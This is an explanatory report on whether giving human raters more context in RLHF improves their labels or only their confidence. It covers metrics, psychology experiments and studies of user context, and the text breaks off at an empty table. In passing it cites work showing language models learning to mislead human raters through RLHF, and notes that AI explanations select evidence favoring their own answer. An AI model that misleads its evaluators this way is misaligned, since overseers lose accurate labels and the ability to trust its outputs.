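# Does giving human raters more context improve their labels or only their confidence?

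## Raters, the context they are shown, and how labels are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities they cannot measure with code, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a letter. They pay people, called raters (or "annotators" in many papers), to read the model's outputs and record a judgment on each, called a label. Developers then fit a second model to the labels, use its scores to train the first, and collect more labels to see whether the training worked.

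When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers often train on the result of that check instead of using human raters. Raters are left with material that is hard to check, and the question and response alone may give them little basis for a judgment. The natural remedy is to show them more context, meaning anything beyond the prompt and the response being judged, such as what the user wanted, sources, an AI system's reasoning, or its suggested label.

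Giving raters more context may improve their judgment, or it may leave their judgment about the same and make them more confident in it. Researchers need several measures to tell which has happened, because the two that are easiest to collect, the raters' confidence and their agreement with one another, can both rise while the final labels get worse.

### Two kinds of label

Most RLHF data consists of preference labels. The rater sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one, usually on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the common variants, which include five-point scales with a tie in the middle and scales with an even number of points, which force a choice. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, then reduced each answer to A or B before training. A preference label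 does not mean that the chosen response is correct, because a rater may have good reason to prefer one response even when both are wrong.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that over 6,400 raters made for the chipmaker Nvidia. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings closest to one another. They dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart and otherwise averaged them. They also limited the context raters could use, allowing them to search the web for evidence but barring them from using language models.

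A correctness label is a rater's judgment of whether an output is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave raters three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and showed them a model's answer and argument. Other raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test inputs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had raters check single sentences from a chatbot's responses. The options included "Accurate", "Unsupported" and "Disputed", and the researchers counted everything except "Accurate" as inaccurate.

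Researchers score correctness labels against a gold label, a reference judgment that they treat as true. For passages, Wen and colleagues used the answer that three to five people settled on without a time limit. For programs, they used a set of tests, 34 per problem on average. Jain and colleagues used the majority judgment of three raters with special training in fact-checking. A gold label is often only a more careful human judgment, and the way researchers select items can make it look more reliable than it is. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should apply a user's stored preferences, kept only items on which three raters were unanimous. This removes mistakes, but also the borderline cases, where a rater would most want help.

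### From labels to a trained model

A reward model turns labels into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs a single number r for a prompt and a response. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, developers adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

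−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all the pairs. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap between A and B is about 1.

This standard loss does not include how sure the rater was, so a hesitant choice counts as much as a firm one. Confidence can still affect training when developers use it to decide which labels to keep. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, fits its reward model only to pairs on which the rater called one response "much better". Such a filter makes sense if surer raters give better labels. If context makes raters surer without improving their labels, the filter lets more bad labels through.

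An outcome reward model is trained on correctness labels. It outputs a probability p that the response is correct, and the loss is −log p when the label is "correct" and −log(1 − p) when it is "incorrect". In the common version that Lambert describes, the model outputs this probability at every token (roughly, every word fragment), and each token gets the whole response's label.

In the last step developers train the original model to write responses with high scores. They maximise

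average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π₀ a copy of it from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the two models' outputs have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Without that penalty, training can find strange text that scores well and serves nobody.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer wants, such as correct programs. The human reward is what raters approve under ordinary working conditions. The training reward is an automatic substitute that developers fit to the human reward. Training increases the training reward. Extra context for raters can help only by bringing the human reward closer to the oracle reward, and it does harm if it moves them further apart.

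### Five kinds of context

Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant whose output has layers that they could show or hide separately. One sample output, on whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, illustrates most of the kinds of context that experiments have tried.

- Task information tells the rater what the response is for: who asked, why, and by what standard to judge. Here it might be that the user is planning a diet and needs quantities. In the limiting case the rater is the user. The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories.
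- Evidence is material that the rater can check directly, with no conclusion attached. The assistant quoted a US government food table (58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of strawberries) and a health page (adults need 40 mg a day).
- An explanation argues from such material to a conclusion: 100 g covers more than a day's need, so strawberries count as a good source. It is an explanation whether or not it describes how the model actually reached its answer.
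- A verdict is a label that an AI system suggests, in this case "Accurate". It may come with a stated confidence, in this case "high (95%)".
- An opposing argument makes the case for the other side. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them. A critique that lists the faults of a response does some of the same work.

In consultancy, which is often compared with debate, one AI system argues for a single answer and the rater decides whether to accept it. In the terms above, the rater sees an explanation and a verdict but no opposing argument.

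Evidence, explanations and verdicts differ mainly in how much of the judging is done before the rater starts. A rater given evidence still has to draw a conclusion from it. An explanation supplies the reasoning, and a verdict lets the rater skip it.

These kinds of context overlap, though. An explanation nearly always reveals its verdict. An AI system also selects the evidence it presents, and that selection can favor one side. The output format that Jain and colleagues taught their assistant required its reasoning to cite every quotation it selected, so it selected quotations as part of building a case. Experiments also tend to combine several kinds of context, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an effect. Jain and colleagues addressed this by comparing nine displays with a group of raters who had no assistance.

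### Accuracy and confidence

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the gold label. For correctness labels, it also helps to separate approvals of wrong outputs from rejections of right ones. Wen and colleagues report the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve. Two groups of raters with the same accuracy can have quite different false positive rates.

Small details of scoring can matter too. Jain and colleagues marked "Can't confidently assess" as an error, so abstaining counted the same as a wrong guess. Under such a rule, context that only made people more willing to answer would raise measured accuracy, because some of the extra guesses would be right.

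Confidence is the probability that a rater puts on being right. Calibration is how closely that stated probability matches the facts: of all the labels given at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use the standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the judgments into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

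ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of judgments in bin m, and N is the total number of judgments. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, it does not show whether people were overconfident or underconfident. Mean confidence minus accuracy shows the direction, with a positive result meaning overconfidence.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct judgments from incorrect ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgment has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

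Calibration and discrimination can vary independently. A rater who says "70%" every time and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration and no discrimination. If a long, fluent explanation adds ten points to each of a well-calibrated rater's confidence ratings and changes nothing else, the AUC stays the same but the rater becomes overconfident. A team that rechecks its least confident labels needs discrimination and can tolerate poor calibration, whereas a team that accepts every label above 90% confidence needs both.

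The Brier score combines confidence and correctness into one number. It is the average of (c − o)², where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better, and a rater who always states 50% confidence scores 0.25.

The meaning of a confidence figure depends partly on what people were asked. Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely the model's answer was to be right, which measures confidence in the answer rather than in one's own label. A rater who is 80% sure that an answer is incorrect has 80% confidence in that label but 20% confidence in the answer.

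The other is how the study paid raters. For judgments of programs, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct decision at full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one, $4 and $2 at 75% confidence, and a flat $2 for "unsure". A rater with no idea could therefore expect $5 from claiming full confidence, $3 from claiming 75%, and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities. Comparisons between conditions with the same pay are safer than the absolute confidence levels. Paying by the Brier score would remove the incentive to overstate confidence, since raters could expect to earn the most by reporting honestly.

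### Agreement and reliance

Agreement is appealing largely because measuring it requires no gold label. Raw agreement is how often two raters give the same label. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among its human raters, above the 60–75% it cites for comparison.

But raters who give the same answer to almost everything will agree a lot without any shared insight. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

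κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect if each rater handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The correction can be drastic. On one set of judgments in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a user's past preferences should shape an answer, two raters agreed 97.75% of the time. Chance alone predicted 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. High agreement on the common label showed nothing about whether the raters could find the exceptions.

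For scales with several points, a weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which is very high for preferences. However, they computed it after removing outlying ratings and contested pairs, and they name that filtering as one reason for the high figure. It therefore describes the dataset they released better than it describes how often raters agreed.

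Even a well-corrected agreement figure can be misleading when raters share a source, because two people who read and believe the same wrong explanation will agree perfectly.

When the context comes from an AI assistant, raters can rely on it too little or too much. Under-reliance is failing to follow the assistant when it is right. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. Jain and colleagues measure under-reliance as the share of errors that assisted raters make on items where the assistant's verdict is right. They measure over-reliance by comparing assisted with unassisted raters on items where the verdict is wrong. The comparison is essential because a rater who errs alongside the assistant might have erred anyway. Their measure of under-reliance has no such baseline, so it also counts mistakes by raters who never looked at the assistant's output.

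Both measures sort items by the final verdict, even in displays that hid the verdict. As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, a wrong verdict can accompany good evidence, and a rater who used that evidence well would be relying on the assistant sensibly.

### When there is no gold label

When raters state a preference, there is often no correct answer for a gold label to record. Several measures can substitute for accuracy, and each captures part of what accuracy would.

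One way to measure label quality is to check how often an outside rater picks the same response as the user it was meant for. This is close to measuring accuracy, but the score has a ceiling because users do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same 75 pairs again after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. If each participant had a settled preference on every pair and recorded it correctly with the same probability both times, that probability would be 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect predictor of their settled preferences would then match only 80% of their labels. The sample is small and the assumption is crude, but we should not expect outside raters to match users' recorded choices 100% of the time, however much context they have.

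Consistency is another stand-in for label quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes four checks: whether a rater gives the same answer to the same item later, to the same content in different words, and to the same pair in the other order, and whether their answers to different items that touch on one value fit together. Some raters fail badly. One person in the data it examines scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which makes it hard to see what preference those scores could measure.

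Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can fail to detect when a rater misunderstands a criterion. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", can pass every check. Information about the task could then improve the labels a great deal without changing their consistency.

Researchers can also check whether the group result is stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly splits its labels into random halves and estimates overall preferences from each half, with a reliability above 0.96. Averages can be that stable even if individual raters are inconsistent, but a bias that all the raters share would also appear in both halves.

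A rater's confirmation or defence of a choice is weaker evidence than it seems. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two responses and then justify the choice. On some trials, the justification page showed the rejected response as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps and often defended the response they had rejected. Some justifications still fitted the original choice, so a missed swap does not prove that the rater had no preference. But the plausible written reasons that many datasets collect are not enough to show that a label is reliable.

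All the consistency measures also have a weakness for studying context, because a rater who sees the same suggested verdict in both sessions and follows it both times looks perfectly consistent. To avoid this problem, researchers can randomly show half the raters one verdict and half the opposite, then count how many labels change with the verdict shown. Those labels depend on the suggestion, however confident the raters say they are.

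### One hundred items

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Take 100 items, each with a gold label of "correct" or "incorrect". An AI assistant gives the right verdict on 70 of them. Raters working alone are right 70% of the time on every item. Raters who see the verdict are right 90% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Assume that raters err independently on each item, so one rater's mistake doesn't make another rater more likely to get that item wrong.

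Individual accuracy rises slightly, from 70% to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%. Raters gain 20 points on the 70 items the assistant gets right and lose 40 points on the 30 it gets wrong, so each rater gains 14 correct labels and loses 12. If the assistant were right on only 66 items and raters behaved the same way, they would be slightly less accurate than on their own.

Two raters agree much more often when they see the verdict. Without it, they are both right or both wrong 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. With it, they agree on 82% of the items where the verdict is right and 58% of those where it is wrong, or 74.8% overall.

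Developers often take a majority vote, which reverses the result. The majority of three raters is right on 78.4% of items when they work without seeing the verdict (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). When they see it, their majority is right on 97.2% of the items where the verdict is right, but on only 21.6% of those where it is wrong. Overall, that is 74.5%, almost four points lower than without the verdict.

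| Measure | Raters alone | Raters who see the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 70% | 72% |
| Agreement between two raters | 58% | 74.8% |
| Cohen's kappa, if both gold labels are equally common in each group of items | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Majority of three correct | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| Majority of five correct | 83.7% | 74.3% |
| Mean stated confidence | 70% | 85% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 13 points |
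| Brier score | 0.2100 | 0.2185 |

Voting cancels out mistakes when raters make them on different items. When raters see the assistant's verdict, their mistakes are concentrated on the same 30 items. Most raters are wrong on those items, so adding more raters doesn't help. A very large panel would approach 100% accuracy without the verdict but only 70% with it, because the majority would copy the assistant, which is right 70% of the time.

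The example overstates how much voting helps raters who work alone. Real items vary in difficulty, so unassisted raters tend to fail on the same ones too. In Jain and colleagues' data, unassisted individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority, with about five and a half ratings per item, was right 80.6% of the time. Five independent raters who were equally good on every item would have reached about 90%. Voting therefore helps less in practice, which leaves less benefit for a shared verdict to remove. Whether it removes any depends on how much more often it makes raters err on the same items.

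If stated confidence then rises from 70% to 85% on every item while accuracy is 72%, the raters are overconfident by 13 points, and the ECE with all judgments in a single bin is 0.13. The AUC is 0.5 before and after the rise because confidence is the same on every item. The Brier score gets slightly worse even though individual accuracy improved.

None of this would be easy to spot without gold labels. Someone auditing the assisted labels might estimate accuracy from the agreement rate by assuming that raters err equally often on every item. Agreement of 74.8% would then imply an accuracy of about 85%, which matches what the raters claim.

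## How more information affects human confidence and accuracy

The raters in that example are invented, but psychologists since the 1960s have found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in real people. They gave people more and more information about a patient, a race or a game, and recorded how often their judgments were right and how sure they felt. Confidence usually rose more than accuracy, which sometimes did not rise at all. These experiments are the main reason to suspect that extra context only makes raters more confident. None involved AI systems, so their relevance depends on how closely a rater's task resembles the tasks in the experiments.

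### Case histories, horse races and ball games

Stuart Oskamp published the best-known of these experiments in 1965. Thirty-two psychologists with varying experience read one person's case history in four instalments, each covering a later period of life. After each instalment they answered 25 questions about the person's personality, to which Oskamp had the answers. The Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter written for CIA analysts, describes a strong rise in confidence and a negligible gain in accuracy. In Oskamp's figures, accuracy rose from 26% to 28% and average confidence from 33% to 53%. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%, and the psychologists barely beat that even with the whole history. Either the history contained little information relevant to the questions, or the psychologists could not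 find it.

Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described a study of eight expert racing handicappers. From 88 variables on a past-performance chart, such as the jockey's record and the days since the horse's last race, each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they would most want. They then predicted the results of 40 past races four times, using their top 5, 10, 20 and then 40 variables. The horses' identities were hidden. *Additional information*, an online chapter on decision-making, gives the percentages. With five variables, the handicappers picked 17% of the winners in fields of ten horses and expected to pick 19%. With 40 variables, they still picked 17% but expected more than 30%. A study of eight people and 40 races could easily have missed a real gain of two or three percentage points, but a gain as large as the rise in confidence would have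 shown.

Individually, three of the eight handicappers got worse with more information, two got better and three stayed about the same, but all eight grew more confident. Slovic also had them judge some races twice. According to the passage reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), their two rankings of the same race differed more when they had more variables. More raw data seems to give each judge more ways to reach a different answer.

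Later work on American football found that more information improved accuracy slightly. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie's *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy. The psychologist Art Markman gives the figures for one of them in *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). People who knew college football well predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams, starting with six performance statistics per team and receiving six more at a time, up to 30. Accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and confidence from 68% to 79%, so overconfidence grew from 5 points to 12.

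More information can also make judgments worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) reports four experiments on predicting professional basketball games. All participants saw the teams' win records and the halftime score, and half also saw the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident but predictions less accurate, because participants who saw them relied less on the statistics. One cause was a tendency to pick familiar teams even when the statistics favored their opponents. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

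Considering more details may make people less accurate even when they learn no new facts. In the 19 experiments of *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, people who first predicted details of a sports game were then worse at predicting who would win. Thinking about the details led them to give less weight to the information that predicted the winner.

### Why confidence rises without accuracy

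One explanation is that judges use only a few pieces of information but think they are using everything they have read. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment in which stock analysts predicted the growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given each factor. In such studies, a statistical model fitted to a person's predictions describes those predictions better than the person's own account does. People underestimate how much their judgments depend on a few major factors. Similarly, *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports that people use less information to reach a conclusion than they expect to.

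Under this explanation, a handicapper would form a ranking from a handful of variables, then read each additional one but hardly change the ranking. Afterwards, the handicapper would remember having considered 40 variables and feel as sure as someone who had combined all 40. Tsai and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that judges do not allow for the mental limits that keep them from using the extra information well.

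A second explanation is that people mistake repetition for corroboration. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely, and a rater finds a clue that is twice as likely to appear if A is correct as if B is. The odds on A are then 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%, and a third to 8 to 1, or 89%. If the second and third clues only restate the first, the odds should stay at 2 to 1. A rater who counts all three as independent will be 89% confident but right 67% of the time. Sports statistics overlap similarly, because a team that gains many yards also tends to score many points.

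Most clues are also ambiguous. Markman suggests that having more of them leaves people freer to pick the ones that fit what they already believe.

The third explanation is how easily a judgment comes to mind. Gill, Swann and Silvera (1998), in *On the Genesis of Confidence*, had students watch a videotaped interview and predict how the person in it had answered questions about their sexual history and their abilities. Some students heard only about the person's studies, plans and home town, while others also heard responses to 15 statements about attitudes and behavior. Some students in each group also knew in advance which traits they would judge, so they could organise what they heard around them. Students who had both the extra information and the list of traits were more confident than the rest, but no more accurate. The accuracy result is weak evidence by itself because the comparison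 included only about 40 people.

In a second experiment, with 101 students, Gill and colleagues also measured how quickly and easily students made their predictions. Students with plenty of well-organised information found the task easiest and were the most confident, but the difference in confidence disappeared after adjusting for ease. They were somewhat more accurate about abilities and somewhat less accurate about sexual history on one of the two measures. Organisation mattered more than quantity, since students with the extra information but no list of traits found judging harder than students with the list and less information. A later experiment in the series suggests that information that only seems relevant enriches an impression much as relevant information does, but plainly irrelevant information does not.

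If people are more confident when a judgment comes easily, a long argument organized around one conclusion should make raters more confident than the same facts in no particular order. AI systems write such arguments fluently, but how the length and style of those arguments affect raters is a separate topic.

### When information did improve judgment

Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, set out to show that a little useless training makes people overconfident. In their first experiment, two groups spent five minutes studying ten handwriting samples, half by Americans and half by Europeans. Only one group saw where each writer came from. Both groups then classified ten new samples and stated their confidence in each answer. Fischhoff and Slovic had picked samples they believed nobody could tell apart, and they expected the labeled examples to raise confidence but not accuracy.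 They then repeated the design with other material.

| Task | Correct, unsolved examples | Correct, solved examples | Confidence, unsolved examples | Confidence, solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 53.3% | 77.0% | 64.5% | 74.5% |
| Malignant or benign ulcers | 58.5% | 76.3% | 59.9% | 70.2% |
| Stocks rising or falling | 44.0% | 49.3% | 67.1% | 64.3% |
| Winner among three horses | 39.1% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 60.3% |
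| European or Asian children's drawings | 52.3% | 54.1% | 67.7% | 66.7% |

Chance accuracy is 33.3% for the horses and 50% for the other tasks. With solved examples, accuracy rose by 24 points on handwriting and 18 on ulcers, while confidence rose by only about 10, so people who had been overconfident about handwriting became slightly underconfident. One solved example of each type was enough for ulcer judgments to reach 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for people who saw no examples. The groups were small, and people joined whichever session suited them, but gains this large are hard to explain that way.

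On the other three tasks, people learned little or nothing from the examples, and their confidence did not rise. They were overconfident from the start, with confidence around 65% whatever the task. When Fischhoff and Slovic warned participants that sorting the drawings might be impossible, and invited them to answer 50% throughout if they felt totally uncertain, only 6 of 76 did so. Fischhoff and Slovic suggest that people who can think of any rule at all ("'rugal pattern' sounds malignant to me") feel that it has some validity. A rater who is overconfident after seeing context may therefore have been just as overconfident before seeing it, and a study needs a no-context group to check this.

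The largest counterexample is *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), which analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. As information came in, accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate. Overconfidence averaged only 3 points, and was 1 point among people who had training and worked in teams.

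Moore and colleagues did not vary the amount of information experimentally, and they designed the tournament to encourage good calibration. Forecasters also learned how the events turned out, whereas raters working on items with no gold label never find out whether they were right. Still, the results rule out any general law that more information only adds confidence. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* also found, in three studies of estimates and predictions, that people who collected more information performed better. Where people chose how much to collect, this may be partly because careful people both collect more and judge better.

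### From handicappers to raters

The argument that extra context will not help raters runs roughly as follows:

1. When people receive more information about a case, their confidence rises more than their accuracy.
2. This happens because of how people handle information, so it should happen in other judgment tasks too.
3. Judging an AI model's output is such a task, and extra context is such information.
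4. Extra context will therefore make raters surer without making their labels much better.

The claim that more information raises people's confidence but not their accuracy fairly summarizes the work by Oskamp, Slovic, and Tsai and colleagues, but the handwriting, ulcer and forecasting results show that it is not a general rule.

The second premise conflates two findings that need different explanations. Flat accuracy may be due more to the task than to the people. A horse race depends partly on luck, so no judge could pick every winner from a chart. If a handicapper's favorite five variables already contained most of the chart's predictive information, even a perfect judge would have gained little from the other 35. But a perfect judge would not have expected to pick 30% of the winners while picking 17%. The unwarranted rise in confidence is a human error, and there is no obvious reason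 raters would be immune to it. Hall and colleagues' result also reflects human error, since the fans would have done better if they had ignored the names.

The third premise is the weakest. Slovic's handicappers chose their variables in order of importance, so each new batch contained variables they had already judged less useful. A rater starts with whatever the prompt and response contain, which may not include the most important fact. That fact can also settle whether a response is correct, while no racing statistic can settle which horse will win. One failed test shows that a program is wrong, if the test is sound, and a food table can show that a stated vitamin content is false.

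But the comparison can also understate the risk of giving raters more context. Nobody chose the figures on the racing chart to persuade the handicappers, whereas an AI system that explains its answer selects material that supports it. This one-sided material may inflate raters' confidence more than neutral statistics would.

### Decisive and redundant information

Imagine two raters who are each deciding whether a model correctly answered a question about a long story. Both have read the model's argument, and both are right 65% of the time on such questions. One then receives the answer key, while the other receives ten more paragraphs of the same argument, all based on the same quotation from the story.

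Both raters feel surer after receiving more context. The first rater's accuracy rises to nearly 100%, and so should their confidence. The second rater's accuracy stays at about 65%, though their confidence may well climb to 80%.

The difference lies in how much the new material depends on whether the answer is correct:

odds after = odds before × P(material if the answer is correct) / P(material if the answer is incorrect)

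How far new information should move a rater's odds that an answer is right depends on the probability of seeing that information if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. Both probabilities must take into account everything the rater already knows. An answer key almost never lists a wrong answer, so the ratio is very large when the key matches the model's answer and close to zero when it does not. The key is decisive because either ratio is far enough from 1 to settle the label. A model asked to defend its answer would write ten more paragraphs whether the answer was right or wrong. If those paragraphs are equally persuasive in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not move. Redundant information also has a ratio near 1.

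Information improves accuracy only if it would change some of the labels, so some useful information should not affect accuracy at all. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that each of a set of answers is correct, and a new source raises that to 90% for two thirds of them and lowers it to 60% for the rest. The rater should still approve every answer, so accuracy and average confidence should both remain 80%. Discrimination improves, though, because the rater now knows which labels are less likely to be correct. Suppose instead that the source raises confidence to 95% for three quarters of the answers and lowers it to 35% for the rest. The rater should now reject that last quarter, which raises accuracy to 87.5%.

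Raters also have to notice the new information and use it. A rater with three minutes may miss the one new and decisive quotation in ten paragraphs. The Center for the Study of Intelligence argues that accuracy depends on knowing which factors are key and having correct values for them, while further detail on familiar or minor factors mostly adds confidence. The solved ulcer cases showed people which signs to look for, which may be why a small number of cases helped so much.

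Redundant material can do harm even when it doesn't change the odds. Fischhoff and Slovic warn that overconfidence may lead people to stop gathering information too early. A rater convinced by ten paragraphs may never open the story and find the sentence that contradicts those paragraphs.

Preference labels often have no answer key. Whether a short response or a thorough one is better may depend on a fact about the person who asked, and that fact may not appear in either response.

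## Context about what the user wanted

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the query "Is coffee good for you?" to show how little a rater may know about what the user needs. Suppose response A lists benefits, such as antioxidants and alertness, and response B is mostly about blood pressure. One rater pictures a healthy adult and picks A, because B would worry that reader needlessly. Another pictures someone with high blood pressure and picks B, because A could harm that reader. Both raters read carefully and reasoned well, but they disagree because they imagined different users.

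One extra line saying that the user has high blood pressure would let both raters judge the responses against the same question. That line is an example of task information, which also includes the earlier conversation and the criteria for judging. Task information seems like the safest kind of context to add because it doesn't argue for either response. There is some evidence that it makes raters agree more, but much less that it makes their labels more accurate. The best evidence on accuracy comes from research on web search.

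### Why raters disagree

The amount of disagreement that task information can remove depends on what causes the disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets that keep every rater's label: MultiPref, with four raters per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Raters took opposite sides on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, far below the 0.89 for HelpSteer3's filtered labels. Agreement can be similarly low in newer data, such as *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), where two raters picked the same answer 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

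Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. The table leaves out disputes over refusals. Its last column is an inference from their examples, not one of their results.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Would facts about the user help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Yes |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | Often, if the user's purpose implies a length |
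| Format | 20% | 32% | Sometimes |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Yes, if they include the user's expertise |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Rarely |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | No, the rater needs evidence |

In one of the ambiguous requests, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters could probably tell which is better if they had a sentence about what the user was trying to do, but no such sentence would settle which of two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans is more charming. The percentages are rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the same examples independently (kappa just under 0.6).

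Some disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs twice, once scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once choosing between the two. The preference implied by a student's scores matched the same student's direct choice 60% of the time, with ties counted as a separate answer. Two different students choosing directly agreed almost as often, at 59%, though weighted kappa showed a wider gap (0.50 against 0.40). Most of the pairs that caused the sharpest disagreement in one format did not do so in the other. The instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant, so a student could easily have used a different standard each time.

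Raters also use scales differently, and knowing more about the user would not fix that. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of scores at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another.

### Whose preference the instructions ask for

Instructions are task information too, and they can change the question raters are answering. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers told raters to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value. Other projects ask raters to imagine being the user, or to apply a developer's rubric. A rater who loves coffee and has normal blood pressure could correctly choose response A when giving their own opinion and response B when imagining being the user.

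Small changes in wording also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters confirmed that the task was the same.

Developers might respond by defining every term until raters agree. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a cautionary story about researchers who sorted television shows by how violent they were. Their coding scheme produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters had a clear question, but few viewers would have thought it was about violence.

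### Adding facts about the user

Malaviya and colleagues tested what happens when raters learn more about the person asking. They took 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to compare models, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each query needed more context. All three models marked 1,881 queries as needing it. For each of these, one of the models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For someone baking a first pumpkin pie, one question was about dietary restrictions, with answers from "None" to "Vegan". The researchers kept only questions that all three models rated important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent user.

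These users are invented but plausible. When 251 people checked 154 of the queries, majorities rated about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

Human raters then compared responses from three pairs of models, with 100 queries per pair and three raters per comparison. Some raters saw only the query and the responses, while others also saw the follow-up answers. In a third condition, the models also had those answers when they wrote their responses. Five AI raters per pair judged responses under the same three conditions.

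| Raters and context | GPT-4o vs Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B vs Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
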